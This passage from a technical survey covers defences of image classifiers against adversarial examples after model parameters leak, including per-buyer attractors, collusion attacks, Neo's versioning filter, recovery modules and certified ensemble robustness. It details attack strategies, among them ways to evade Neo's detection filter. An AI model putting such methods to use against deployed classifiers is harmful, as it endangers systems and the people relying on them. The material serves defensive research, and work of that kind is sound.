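The division makes the scores add up to 1. One version of Rᵢ uses attractors, which cover the smooth surface of the model's scores with steep bumps and holes in places that differ from copy to copy. For each class, the seller does the following:

1. Draw a set of random patterns the size of an image, using the buyer's secret seed.
2. Multiply the image by each pattern and add up the values, which gives one number per pattern.
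3. Measure how far each number lies from the nearest point on an evenly spaced grid.
4. Combine the distances into a score between 0 and 1 that is higher when they are small.

A tiny change to the image can move these numbers onto the grid, so an attacker's search tends to follow the attractors rather than the original model. The cosine similarity between the input gradients of two copies with the same M was close to zero, and lower on average than between those of two separately trained networks.

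The other version costs practically nothing. It shuffles the original model's own scores in an order πᵢ that differs between buyers and adds them back at reduced strength:

Rᵢ(x) = α · πᵢ(M(x))

Zhang and colleagues used α = 0.8 for CIFAR-10. Suppose there are only three classes, cat, ship and dog, and the original model is certain that a picture shows a cat. Copy 1 adds 0.8 times the cat's probability to the ship's score, 0.8 times the dog's to the cat's score, and 0.8 times the ship's to the dog's score. The cat scores 1 and the ship 0.8, so copy 1 answers "cat". If an attacker shifts probability from cat to ship, copy 1 answers "ship" as soon as the original model gives the ship more than 17%. Copy 2 still answers "cat" at that point, because it shuffles the other way and adds 0.8 times the ship's probability to the cat's score.

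But the attacker doesn't have to stop at 17%. Once the original model gives the ship more than 83%, copy 2 also answers "ship". For an undefended network, the extra change needed is often small.

The published tests used three attacks that stop early: Boundary attack, HopSkipJump and GeoDA. These attacks use only the model's predictions to search for the smallest change to an image that fools the attacker's own copy. The table shows how often the resulting CIFAR-10 images also fooled another buyer's copy.

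| How the copies differ | Boundary (%) | HopSkipJump (%) | GeoDA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate training | 5.5 | 5.8 | 27.0 |
| Shuffled scores | 22.7 | 34.0 | 20.5 |
| Attractors | 3.7 | 2.5 | 9.2 |
| Attractors and separate training | 3.7 | 2.5 | 5.3 |

The first row suggests that these attacks were weak. Two undefended networks that differ only in the randomness of their training would normally share far more weaknesses than 5.5% implies. Zhou and colleagues also found that their attacks transferred much better when they aimed for a wider margin.

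With attractors, however, each copy needs only 2 kilobytes of extra storage and 0.4 milliseconds of extra computation per image, on top of the usual 3.5. A separately trained copy needs about 78 megabytes of storage and takes over an hour to train on one graphics card. Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images fell from 96.3% to 94.5% with attractors and to 94.0% with shuffled scores.

Zhang and colleagues assume that buyers can't read the parameters, because the model runs on the seller's server or in protected hardware. Their scheme depends heavily on this assumption. A thief who extracts one copy's parameters can remove Rᵢ from the sum and keep M. By the usual count only one member has leaked, but M is the most important part of all n copies. Since accuracy fell by only about two points, Rᵢ seldom changes M's prediction when M is confident. An attacker who makes M as confident about a false ship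 as it is about real ships should therefore fool nearly every buyer's copy.

Combining rewriting with separate training removes the common original, but it also brings back the hour of training per copy.

### Buyers who combine their copies

In a collusion attack, several buyers pool their copies, or one person buys under several names. Zhang and colleagues designed one in three steps:

1. Average the outputs of all the colluders' copies.
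2. Run DeepFool, which repeatedly moves the image towards the nearest class boundary, on the average.
3. Keep only images that fool every colluder's copy, and use them on the victim's.

DeepFool needs gradients, so this test assumes that the colluders have somehow recovered the parameters. If their copies share the same original model M, the average of the copies is M plus the average of the attractors, apart from scaling. Averaging partly cancels the attractors because they differ between copies, but it does not cancel M.

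The attack direction can be slow to approach the original model's gradient as the attacker averages over more copies. Suppose the original's gradient has length 1, and each copy's attractors add a gradient of length 10 at right angles to it and to those of the other copies. With one copy, the attack direction has a cosine of 0.10 with the original's gradient. Averaging the gradients of eight copies raises this to 0.27, and averaging forty raises it to 0.53. The third step also helps the attacker, since an image that fools many different copies probably exploits the original.

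Zhang and colleagues ran the attack on separately trained copies, with and without attractors. In both cases, the attack succeeded more often with more colluders. Attractors lowered the success rate, but their advantage shrank steadily as the number of colluders grew.

### Attractors that change with the image

In *Adaptive Attractors*, Zhang, Fang and Chang (2023) found that this attack's success rate rose linearly with the number of copies and would eventually reach 100%. They compared each successful attack's effect on the original model with its effect on the attractors. Usually one of the two accounted for almost all of the change. The original model did so mainly when the image started near a class boundary. With eight colluders, the attractors contributed less.

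They therefore let the attractors' weight depend on the image:

Mᵢ(x) = [M(x) + α(x) · Aᵢ(x)] / ‖M(x) + α(x) · Aᵢ(x)‖₁

Aᵢ(x) holds the attractor scores. The weight α(x) depends on the gap between the original model's two highest probabilities and follows a U-shaped curve. If the gap is large, α is just below

gap / (highest score in Aᵢ − lowest score in Aᵢ)

which is the most the attractors can have without any risk of changing the answer. With a gap of 0.9 and attractor scores between 0.2 and 0.7, for example, α is just under 1.8. If the gap is below 0.2, α is as large as possible without costing more than half a percentage point of accuracy on such images. In between, it is close to zero. Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images was 95.1%, slightly better than with fixed attractors.

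Under the DeepFool collusion attack, the success rate levelled off at about 15%, even with forty copies. Zhang, Fang and Chang also adapted the boundary attack so that the image had to fool every colluder's copy at each step. As copies were added, this attack's success rate rose more slowly than it did against fixed attractors. They could run it with at most ten copies on CIFAR-10 and eight on traffic signs, and it was unclear whether the rate was levelling off.

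The plateau at 15% may come from gradient masking. Part of the design's purpose is that α changes as the image moves, so that an attack chases a moving target and fails to settle. The attacks did indeed have trouble with the attacker's own copy:

| Attack on the attacker's own copy (CIFAR-10) | Fixed attractors (%) | Adaptive attractors (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | 59.1 | 28.8 |
| HopSkipJump | 97.5 | 44.3 |
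| GeoDA | 94.8 | 25.6 |

The 2023 tests limited changes to an ℓ₂ distance of 1.0. The fixed-attractor figures are identical to those from 2021, so if the 2021 tests had no such limit, the limit explains part of the drop. Either way, the classifier inside is an ordinary undefended network, so an attacker who has all the parameters of a copy and still fails to fool it is using the wrong attack. A better attack leaves out the attractors, just as the adaptive attack on the ensemble with image-cleaning front ends left out the front ends.

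### Collusion as a partial leak

If m buyers collude, using the known parameters of their own copies to attack another buyer, they are in the same position as an attacker who knows m of n ensemble members and targets a hidden one. The main difference is the size of n. With 1,000 distinct copies, 40 colluders and a transfer rate t of 15%, the attack fools 18.4% of all copies by the formula above, and the colluders' own copies account for only 4 percentage points of that. With Abdelnabi and Fritz's eight networks, one of them known and t = 10%, the share is about 21%, and users of the known network make up more than half of it. A seller of many copies therefore gains most from lowering t, while a company with only a few models also gains a lot from adding another.

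Even a low t can be too high if many users see the same input. On traffic signs, attacks on one copy with fixed attractors fooled another copy between 0.5% and 8.4% of the time, depending on the attack. At these rates, if 10,000 cars with different copies pass an altered sign, between 50 and 840 would misread it, and the attacker doesn't need to know which ones.

No published attack seems to target adaptive attractors or Abdelnabi and Fritz's networks directly. The closest evidence comes from Nasr and colleagues' work on Gmail's file classifier, where an attacker with the public copy overcame dissimilar gradients by training more substitute models.

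Nasr and colleagues also trained a private copy on attacks against the public one. This protected the copy against small changes, but attacks that altered more bytes than the training had covered almost always succeeded. Training on 10-byte changes lowered accuracy on unaltered files from 99% to 97%, and training on 15-byte changes lowered it to below 90%. Attackers could also train their substitute models the same way.

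A company might also hold the unused models in reserve to replace any that leak. However, *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning* (Ding, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2024) found that earlier methods for making models different did much worse in this setting than its own.

### Tracing an attack to its source

If every copy is different, an adversarial example may reveal which copy the attacker used. Shumailov and colleagues give each network a key, which is an inequality such as 2x² + 3x + 5 < 6. Training penalises internal values x that violate the inequality, so ordinary images rarely produce them. If an image made on another copy does produce them, the network raises an alarm.

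The detector gave more protection than the differences between networks did. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, one version of Carlini and Wagner's attack reduced a copy with another key to 20.6% accuracy, compared with 15.0% for an ordinary network trained separately, but the detector flagged 95.5% of these images. It missed almost all the PGD images, though the other copy still classified about 61% of them correctly. The attacks were not designed to avoid the large internal values that trigger the detector, so a better-informed attacker might have triggered it less often.

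To trace attacks, Shumailov and colleagues trained a classifier on 5,000 adversarial images made from model copies with four different keys. For a simple one-step attack, 90% of its attributions to the two most distinctive keys were correct, compared with just over half of its attributions to two similar keys. When several kinds of attack were mixed together, it recognised fewer than 30% of the images made with the distinctive keys. This is too unreliable to accuse a customer based on one image, though a long series of attacks might give a clearer answer.

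Collusion makes tracing harder too. *BlackCATT* (2026) studies leaked models in federated learning, where each participant's copy contains a hidden mark. Simple marks identified a single leaker about as well as the paper's own method, but failed when several participants averaged their parameters before leaking the result. *BlackCATT* trains its marks against random averages of this kind, and they mostly survived when colluders instead took each layer from a randomly chosen copy. Removing weights from the merged model hid more of the colluders but made the model less accurate. However, these marks identify a leaked model file, so someone who keeps the file private and publishes only adversarial images would have to be traced through the images.

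## Replacing models after a leak

A company that sells different copies of a model has to train them all before the first sale, because customers use them at the same time. A company that runs its model on its own server can use the members of its ensemble one at a time, replacing each one when it leaks. After i leaks, member i + 1 answers every query, and the attacker knows members 1 to i, so m = i, and can use them all in a joint attack. Unlike routinely renewing a pool of models, this only works if someone notices each leak.

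The simplest way to replace a leaked model is to retrain the same network from a new random start, but this gives limited protection, as Nasr and colleagues found with Gmail's file classifier. Collecting new training data for the replacement can be impractical. For example, one set of about 10,000 photographs of skin lesions took 20 years to assemble.

*Post-breach Recovery* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2022) proposed a measure for such schemes called the number of breaches recoverable (NBR), which is how many successive leaks a service survives before attacks built on the leaked versions succeed too often against the next one. An NBR of 0 means that the first replacement fails. The paper set the limit at a 20% success rate for attacks that aim for a chosen wrong class, which is generous to the defender if the attacker can keep trying new images.

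### Versions with hidden training data

Neo, the system that Shan and colleagues built, trains each version on the company's own data plus some unrelated "hidden" images. Every class gets its own set of hidden images, which carry that class's label. One version of a CIFAR-10 classifier might learn that one kind of computer-generated face is a cat and another kind is a ship, while the next version learns different kinds. Training minimises

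Σ L(F(x), y) + λ · Σ L(F(x′), c)

where the first sum covers the ordinary images x with their labels y, the second covers the hidden images x′ with their assigned classes c, and λ sets the weight of the hidden images. The faces come from a generative network that turns 512 random numbers into a picture. Drawing those numbers from around a different centre gives a different kind of face, so the supply of possible versions is practically unlimited.

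An attacker might try to attack only the part of the network that handles real photographs and ignore the part that handles faces. To make this harder, Neo adds a term that pushes the network to represent a class's hidden and real images similarly. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most 0.7 percentage points on the four tasks tested: CIFAR-10, ImageNet, skin cancer diagnosis and recognising 1,283 people's faces.

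The hidden images do little to stop attacks from transferring. Averaged over the four tasks and three attack methods, attacks succeeded 97.2% of the time on the leaked versions and 86.6% on the next version. Neo's protection therefore comes from a filter that runs alongside the versions, without which their NBR would be about 0.

### The filter

An attack usually fits the models it was built on better than it fits any other model. Neo's filter looks for this difference by running every input through all the leaked versions as well as the current one. Let y be the class that the current version chooses for input x. The filter computes

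Δ(x) = max over j ≤ i of [L(Fᵢ₊₁(x), y) − L(Fⱼ(x), y)]

and flags x as an attack if Δ(x) ≥ T. The loss L is −log of the probability for class y, so each bracket equals log(pⱼ/pᵢ₊₁), which is large if leaked version j is much more confident in the answer than the current version. To choose T, the owner computes Δ for ordinary images and picks the value that only a tolerable share of them exceed, such as 5%.

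Suppose two versions have leaked and T is 0.5. The table shows the probability each version assigns to the current version's answer for three pictures of a cat.

| Picture | Answer | Current version | Leaked version 1 | Leaked version 2 | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | cat | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| Attack that barely transfers | dog | 0.45 | 0.999 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Attack that transfers well | dog | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.20 |

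The filter catches the barely successful attack but misses the other one, because no probability can exceed 1 and so Δ cannot exceed −log pᵢ₊₁. With T = 0.5, the filter cannot flag any image that the current version classifies with more than 61% confidence, so an attack that makes a hidden version confidently wrong will always get through.

The attacks in Shan and colleagues' tests were evidently not that strong. On CIFAR-10, Δ for ordinary images was centred on 0 and stayed below about 0.5, while Δ for PGD images made from one leaked version averaged 1.62. At that value, the leaked version gives the wrong class about five times the probability that the new version does, so the new version can give that class a probability of at most 20%, which is very low for the winning class out of ten.

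The filter also doesn't catch wrong answers that the leaked versions don't share. If the leaked versions classify an altered image of a cat as "dog" and the current version classifies it as "frog", the leaked versions give "frog" a low probability and Δ is negative. Shan and colleagues note that such disagreements are easy to spot, but they count an attack as successful only if it produces the attacker's chosen class, so NBR doesn't count these errors.

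### A theorem about two parallel lines

Shan and colleagues prove a lower limit on the gap in loss for a very simple case. Near the attacked image x′, they approximate the leaked model F and its replacement G by straight lines with the same slope:

F(x′) = a · x′ + b

G(x′) = a · x′ + b + D

The loss is now the squared distance from the attacker's target value y. Let u = y − F(x′) be the error that remains on the leaked model. The attacker has made u² smaller than some small number γ. The replacement's loss is (u − D)², so the gap is

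(u − D)² − u² = D² − 2uD

Since u is at most √γ, the gap is at least D(D − 2√γ). With γ = 0.01 and D = 0.4, for example, it is at least 0.08, and a threshold below that catches every transferred attack. With D = 0.15, the lower limit is negative and guarantees nothing. The theorem also covers less certain cases. If u is equally likely to take any value between −√γ and √γ, the gap exceeds

T = D(D + 2√γ − 4√γ · p)

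with probability p.

The proof of another part of the theorem shows only that some attacks fail to transfer if D > √γ′ − √γ, where γ′ is the largest loss at which the replacement still gives the attacker's class. The theorem states that all attacks fail in that case, but this is true only if D > √γ′ + √γ.

Two parallel lines have identical gradients, so the theorem assumes that the versions differ only by a shift. The theorem explains why the filter might work, but it doesn't show how large D is for real networks. It also suggests that an attacker who knew D could defeat the filter by stopping at u = D/2, where both models have a loss of D²/4 and the gap is zero. Neo therefore relies on the attacker not knowing which direction the next version will shift. A joint attack on several leaked versions has to compromise between their shifts, and that compromise probably works better against the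 next version too.

### How many leaks Neo survived

After one leak, the filter flagged at least 99.3% of attacks on every task when the owner accepted false alarms on 5% of ordinary images, and at least 98.9% when the owner accepted them on 1%. On CIFAR-10, the filter became gradually less effective against joint PGD attacks as more versions leaked. With seven leaked versions, the average Δ had fallen from 1.62 to 0.60 and the filter caught 81% of attacks.

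Shan and colleagues compared Neo with ensembles whose members were trained to resist attacks made against one another. They deployed one member at a time, replacing it with an unused one after each leak. They also tested trapdoors, a defence that plants a pattern in each version so that attacks tend to move towards it and can be recognised. The table gives the range of average NBR over three attacks (PGD, Carlini and Wagner's attack, and EAD).

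| Method | CIFAR-10 | Skin cancer | Faces | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRS | 0.4–0.7 | 0.5–0.9 | 0.5–0.7 | 0.1–0.4 |
| Abdelnabi and Fritz | 1.4–1.7 | 1.2–1.5 | 1.1–1.5 | 0.2–0.7 |
| The same, with varied architectures | 1.1–1.3 | 1.2–1.7 | 1.4–1.8 | 0.2–0.8 |
| Trapdoors | 1.1–1.6 | 0.9–1.3 | 1.1–1.4 | 1.2–1.4 |
| Neo | 7.1–9.1 | 7.5–9.8 | 7.9–10.9 | 7.5–9.7 |

(Shan and colleagues give Neo's highest CIFAR-10 value as 9.1 in one place and 9.7 in another.)

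PGD was the most effective attack against Neo on every task, although Carlini and Wagner's attack and EAD are usually considered stronger. Those two attacks fit the leaked versions more closely, which makes them easier to detect. For the same reason, Neo's NBR rose when PGD had a larger perturbation budget.

The result for Abdelnabi and Fritz's networks contradicts their own tests, in which the hidden network stayed more than 90% accurate under joint attacks on three others. Shan and colleagues used attacks aimed at a chosen class, and these may have worked better against networks that had learnt to resist untargeted attacks. But the networks Shan and colleagues retrained were also only 86% accurate on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, compared with about 94% in the original work, so the training probably went less well.

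The comparison also favours Neo because only Neo had a filter. The ensembles relied on low transfer alone, and their transfer was lower than that of Neo's own versions. A company could combine versions that resist transfer with a filter for the attacks that still get through.

### Attacks that try to fit less closely

An attacker who knows about the filter needs images that fool the next version of the model without fitting the leaked versions too well. Shan and colleagues tried several ways to make such images, giving the attacker 10% of the training data and the generative network that produced the hidden images.

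| Attacker's method | Change in Neo's NBR |
|---|---|
| Transform the image or drop pixels at each step | −0.4 to −1.0 |
| Stop at 90–99% confidence on the leaked versions | −0.8 to +0.2 |
| Move the image until its loss should just pass the filter | less than 1 lower |
| Train substitutes on the leaked versions' answers | up to 1.6 lower |
| Remove the hidden images' influence and add new ones | up to 1.7 lower |

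The last method reduced Neo's NBR against PGD on CIFAR-10 from 7.1 to 5.4. An attacker who randomly deleted 30% of each leaked version's weights and retrained the rest reduced it to about 5.5. Deleting more weights helped the defender, because the altered networks became too different from the next version for attacks to transfer.

When the attacker moved images towards the filter's threshold, fewer than 36% of them fooled the new version, but 37% of those that did also got past the filter. An attacker needs both high transfer and a small gap, which the common-weakness attack, published a year after Neo, should provide. The attacker could also set aside one of the leaked versions, attack the others, and keep only the images that the spare version confidently misclassifies. Shan and colleagues tested neither approach, and they expect stronger attacks than the ones they tried to appear.

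### Running costs and conditions

Neo gets slower with every leak, because each input has to pass through all the retired versions. After seven leaks, classifying an image took 35 milliseconds instead of 5 for CIFAR-10, and 91 instead of 13 for ImageNet. Running the versions in parallel on several graphics cards would reduce the delay but not the total computation.

The filter also raises false alarms. If one input in 1,000 is an attack and the filter flags 5% of ordinary inputs, it raises about 50 false alarms for every attack it catches. With no false alarms, Neo still had an NBR of at least 4.1 against PGD. The current version classifies the flagged ordinary images with low confidence, so it would have misclassified some of them anyway.

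If the retired versions stay on the server, someone who breaks in for the first time after seven leaks gets eight versions at once. An NBR of seven therefore means seven leaks in total, even if a different attacker causes each one.

The scheme also assumes that the attacker cannot obtain the full training data, query the new version freely or find a similar model elsewhere. The company has to keep the training data offline, because a thief who has it can train new versions the same way and attack them all together. Assuming the data stays secret is reasonable for private medical images but not for public photographs.

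Above all, someone has to detect the leak. Intrusion detection may reveal it, or the company may trace strange errors back to the model. Until then, the attacker has white-box access to the version in use. If a model leaks every two years and the company takes six months to notice each leak, the service is fully exposed for a quarter of the time, however high its NBR is.

Adversarial training would limit the damage during those six months, but it could make the replacement easier to attack. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) trained 36 architectures adversarially and found that attacks built on these models transfer to other models better than attacks built on normally trained ones.

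### Choosing the hidden data deliberately

Neo picks its hidden images at random and relies on its filter to stop the many attacks that transfer between versions. Ding and colleagues instead choose hidden data to reduce transfer. They measure what they call compound transfer, the success of attacks built using all the earlier versions together.

Their theory uses a classifier that separates two classes with a straight line. The training data form two discs, one far to the left and one far to the right. A single hidden point between the discs, labelled as belonging to the right-hand class, is enough to tilt the line. The tilted line puts part of the left side into the wrong class, and this roughly triangular area contains every possible attack. Ding and colleagues define compound transfer as

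area of (Aᵢ ∩ U) / area of U

where Aᵢ is the area of possible attacks on version i and U is the union of these areas for all earlier versions.

If the lines for versions 1 and 2 lean in opposite directions, their triangles lie at opposite ends and do not overlap, so compound transfer is zero. Two hidden points chosen at random would tilt the lines the same way half the time. From version 3 onwards, some overlap is unavoidable, but the owner can shift the line to make the new triangle smaller. In one worked case, the first two triangles each have an area of 61.4 and the third, which lies inside the first, has an area of 21.4, so compound transfer is 21.4/122.8, or about 17%. By the theorem, choosing successive versions this way keeps compound transfer below a limit that grows with the number of versions. In the worked case, the limit is 17% for four versions, 32% for six, 37% for eight and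 40% for ten.

These percentages are shares of the possible attacks, not success rates against a clever attacker. The smaller triangles share a corner with the larger ones, and that corner is furthest past the boundary. An attacker who pushes the input as far as possible would reach it and fool every version that leans the same way. The theorem doesn't rule this out because it places no limit on the size of the change, though a tight limit might.

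For neural networks, Ding and colleagues turned the idea into a search:

1. Train an ordinary model and record its internal features for each image.
2. Take features from the edge of a class and multiply them by 1.1 to 1.5, which moves them away from the real data.
3. Alter 2,000 generated images until their features match one of these points.
4. Add the images to the training data of the class that needs protection, and train a new version from scratch.
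5. Repeat this with other points to get a pool of 50 candidates.
6. After a leak, run a joint PGD attack on all the leaked versions and deploy the candidate that it fools least often.

They search because no simple rule worked. The distance between two versions' hidden points did not predict how well attacks transferred between them.

The next table gives the attack's success rate (%) on CIFAR-10 against the version that replaces the last leaked version. An image counts only if it fooled at least one leaked version.

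| Leaked versions | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen hidden data | 7 | 26 | 35 | 51 | 61 | 71 | 75 |
| The same, with Neo's filter | 1 | 7 | 10 | 20 | 25 | 25 | 22 |

On average, an attack on one version fooled another 19% of the time, but a joint attack after seven leaks succeeded 75% of the time. Testing versions in pairs would therefore have badly underestimated the joint attack. When the attacker submitted only images that had fooled all seven leaked versions, the success rate was 84% without the filter and 28% with it.

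Under the 20% rule, these versions have an NBR of 1 without the filter and about 4 with it. Neo's NBR of 7.1 is higher, but it was measured under different conditions. When Ding and colleagues retested Neo's random choice of hidden images under their own conditions, attacks after seven leaks succeeded 99.9% of the time without the filter and 56% with it. In the original tests, Neo was on average still within the 20% limit after seven leaks.

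Part of the difference may come from the number of classes with hidden data. Neo normally gives every class its own hidden data, but this test protected only the class that the attacker was targeting. With three protected classes, the success rate against Neo with its filter fell to 49%. Ding and colleagues also trained their versions for 20 passes through the data instead of 100. An NBR of seven depends heavily on how the evaluator sets up the test, so a company should measure the NBR of its own models before relying on it. The comparison within one set-up is more reliable. In that comparison, the deliberate choice cut the success rate after seven leaks from 56% to 22%.

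The search picks the candidate that does best against joint PGD, which is also the main attack in the evaluation, so the results may overstate how well the search works. It still did better than random choice, retraining and TRS against Carlini and Wagner's attack and EAD.

Training the pool takes far longer than the other steps. For CIFAR-10, training 50 candidates takes about 29 minutes per pass through the data on one graphics card, or just under ten hours in total. TRS needs more than 100 minutes per pass for only eight models. Training still required too much computation for Ding and colleagues to test ImageNet. A company can train the pool in advance and replace a leaked model immediately, but it should keep the spare versions off the server, or one break-in could expose the whole sequence.

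### Adding a small module to the leaked model

Retraining a very large model after each leak may be too expensive. In *Fast adversarial robustness recovery from model parameter exposure*, Shin, Yun and Bae (2026) keep the leaked model's weights and insert a small module after its first layer. The module is meant to clean up the features before an attacker's change can spread through the network. Training changes only the module and some running averages in the network.

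The module treats the features x as something that moves over time, according to

dx/dt = −Wᵀσ(Wx) − εx + F(x₀)

Here x₀ holds the original features, W is a convolution, σ replaces negative values with zero, ε is 0.12 and F is a small learned function. The terms with W and ε move the features downhill on an energy surface with a single lowest point, which brings the features of an attacked image closer to those of the original image. The attacker's change still has some effect through F(x₀), so training has to make F pass on as little of that change as possible. Shin and colleagues also fix the scale of W so that a 3 × 3 convolution can enlarge a change by a factor of at most three, however many channels it has. Without this limit, training became unstable.

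The module is trained to correct images produced by attacking the leaked model with PGD. In the main test, the attacker has the leaked model but not the new module, and hopes that attacks on the old system transfer to the new one. The table compares the module with adversarial fine-tuning of the entire network, using VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 after 50 epochs.

| Images | Fine-tuning (%) | New module (%) |
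|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 76.9 | 90.4 |
| Standard attacks on the leaked model | 75.6 | 84.8 |
| Attacks designed to transfer | 74.6 | 80.0 |

In their summary, Shin and colleagues attribute the 84.8% and 90.4% to training on 5% of the data, but their detailed results list these figures for the full 50 passes. The results they report for 5% of the data are for two other networks, which reached 73% to 75% under attack. That is much better than fine-tuning after a full pass (42% to 69%) but slightly or well below the best that fine-tuning eventually reached (73% to 82%). The module's main advantage is therefore that it achieves a partial recovery quickly.

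The comparison also favors the module, because it was trained and tested on attacks against the leaked model. Fine-tuning used attacks on the network as it changed, which prepares the network for a stronger attacker. Even with this advantage, the module was sometimes less accurate than fine-tuning. With a WideResNet on CIFAR-100, it was 46.1% accurate under attacks designed to transfer, compared with 55.6% for fine-tuning.

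In another test, the module's parameters leaked too, every three passes through the data, and Shin and colleagues restarted it from new random weights each time. Accuracy dropped after each leak and recovered quickly. They then let the attacker store up to 30 leaked versions. A module trained on attacks against the average of the stored weights failed after 10 to 12 leaks, but one trained on the average of all the versions' gradients stayed stable through 30. Shin and colleagues compare this with the 8 to 10 leaks that Neo survived, but Neo's figure counts leaks until targeted attacks pass a 20% limit, while theirs is based on classification accuracy.

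All the versions in this scheme share one frozen network, so an attacker with the original model already knows nearly all the parameters of every replacement. The unknown part is as small as the secret layers and keys that attackers bypassed by training a substitute. Someone with the leaked network and a little data could train several modules as quickly as the defender does and attack them jointly. Shin and colleagues didn't test this attack. If it works, inserting another module won't help for long, and the owner will have to retrain the network.

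## Guarantees that hold whatever has leaked

Replacing models, hiding keys and lowering transfer all make a successful change to the input harder to find. For some inputs, a company can instead prove that no such change exists within the perturbation budget, so an attacker cannot find one even with stolen parameters. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) defines a classifier as robust at an input if every change within the budget leaves its answer the same. This definition does not depend on what the attacker knows.

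### A majority that no change can overturn

If all n members classify an input x correctly, and no single change within the budget fools more than k of them at once, then at least n − k members still classify it correctly after any allowed change. When k < n/2, those members form a majority, so the vote is correct. This holds however many members' parameters the attacker knows, because it covers every allowed change, including the one an attacker with all n sets of parameters would choose.

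Real members also make mistakes on unaltered inputs. If e members are already wrong on x and no change fools more than k of the others, at least n − e − k members stay right. The vote is then safe if

e + k < n/2

With nine members and k = 3, the vote can tolerate one member that errs on the clean input. If two err, only four votes for the correct class are certain, and the attacker wins if the other five agree on a wrong class.

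Finding k is the hard part. The easiest method is to compute, for each member separately, a distance within which its correct answer provably cannot change. If five members have distances of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, their vote is guaranteed to be correct up to a distance of 0.4, because at least three members are still correct.

Separate certificates can miss much of an ensemble's robustness, though. Suppose three linear members each have a lead of 0.9, and their gradients are perpendicular and have length 1. An ℓ₂ change of length 0.9 can fool any one of them. Fooling two requires moving 0.9 in each of two perpendicular directions, a change of length 0.9√2 = 1.27. The vote is therefore safe up to 1.27, although no member is safe beyond 0.9. Averaging the leads is safe up to 0.9√3 = 1.56 here, but averages have no general k-of-n guarantee because one member with an extreme lead can outweigh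 all the others.

### Certifying several networks together

In *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles*, Jonas and Evans computed such guarantees for ensembles of small neural networks, assuming the attacker knows every member. They considered averaging, majority vote and unanimity as combining rules.

In principle, any method for certifying a single network works on an averaged ensemble, because the ensemble is one wide network whose final linear layer averages the members' scores. The certificate also guarantees that the members can't all choose the same wrong class. If the average score for the correct class stays above the average for a wrong class, at least one member must score the correct class higher than that wrong class.

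Jonas and Evans first tried an exact method, mixed-integer programming, on two very small networks. The averaged pair was provably robust on more test images than either network alone at every ℓ₁ distance they tested, but the method was too slow for larger networks. Brau and colleagues point out that exact verification is NP-complete for common networks. Jonas and Evans therefore switched to a faster method that draws a larger, simpler region around all the outputs an attacker could reach. If the whole region gives the correct class, the image is safe. Otherwise the image may still be safe, but the method can't prove it.

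They trained each member to be robust on only some of the handwritten digits in MNIST. With five members, for example, one protected 0s and 5s and another protected 1s and 6s. The table gives their results for an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. For the two-member ensemble, it shows results for the better of two ways to divide the digits.

| Members | Rule | Certified (%) | Wrong on clean images (%) | Rejected clean images (%) |
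|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 72.7 | 5.0 | – |
| 2 | Average | 78.1 | 3.0 | – |
| 2 | Unanimity | 77.3 | 1.5 | 6.0 |
| 5 | Average | 85.3 | 1.7 | – |
| 5 | Unanimity | 84.1 | 0.3 | 8.1 |
| 10 | Average | 85.6 | 1.5 | – |
| 10 | Unanimity | 85.4 | 0.1 | 9.7 |

The unanimity figures are slightly too low because Jonas and Evans certified those members separately. By their theorem, unanimity is safe on every image where the average is safe. Going from five members to ten gained almost nothing. Jonas and Evans repeated the test at budgets from 0.01 to 0.20, and the two-member average certified more images than the single network at every budget up to 0.1, the value used in training.

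Almost no images could be certified for a majority vote of five, probably because of how the members were trained. The member that protected 0s and 5s had a certificate for 88.0% of those digits but only 16.7% of all digits, so it protected practically nothing else. A certified majority needs three members that are robust on the same image, and each digit had only one. A company that wants to use the k-of-n guarantee should train every member to be robust on every class.

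The proof also has to cover the combining rule. A cascading ensemble tries its members in order and uses the first one that can certify its own answer. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal et al., 2022) showed that the certificates of such ensembles can be false. Suppose member 1 can't certify its answer for an image, but member 2 certifies "cat". A small change to the image might let member 1 certify "dog", and the ensemble's answer would then change to "dog" even though both members' certificates are true.

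Weighted averages avoid this problem. *Enhancing Certifiable Robustness via a Deep Model Ensemble* (2019) chose the weights to maximise a provable lower limit on the ensemble's lead. Compared with a single member, the resulting ensembles of three to five members made fewer errors on clean images and had certificates for a larger share of images. When all the members had the same architecture, the best weights were nearly equal.

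### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee for classifiers that are too large for these methods:

1. Make many copies of the image, and add fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each.
2. Classify every copy, and answer with the most frequent class.
3. From the counts, compute a cautious lower estimate of p, the probability that a noisy copy gets this class.

No ℓ₂ change shorter than R can then alter the answer, where

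R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. It is 0 for p = 0.5, 1.28 for p = 0.9 and 2.33 for p = 0.99. With σ = 0.5, a class that wins 90% of the noisy copies is safe up to a distance of 0.64, and one that wins 99% is safe up to 1.16.

The formula works because moving the image a short distance hardly changes the set of noisy copies. A copy of the altered image could almost as easily have come from the original, so the classifier returns each label about as often for one set as for the other. If the attacker moves the image by r, Φ⁻¹(p) falls by at most r/σ for any classifier, so p stays above one half as long as r is below R.

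An attacker who has all the parameters gains nothing within this distance. Resubmitting the same image also helps the attacker much less than it would against an ensemble that draws one member per query, because each answer is based on thousands of noisy copies of the image.

Ensembles can help by raising p. Noise affects each network differently, and averaging several networks cancels some of these effects, as *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2022) showed. If averaging raises p from 0.90 to 0.95, the safe distance at σ = 0.5 grows from 0.64 to 0.82. Running a single network on more noisy copies of the input helps less, because it only makes the estimate of p more precise.

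### How diversity and large leads help

Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond*, worked out when an average of several members is robust. Let d̄ be the members' average lead over one of the wrong classes, in probability, and let ḡ be the average of the gradients of these leads. The number β limits how fast each member's gradient can change, as in the bound from *TRS*. The ensemble's answer is safe within a distance r if, for every wrong class,

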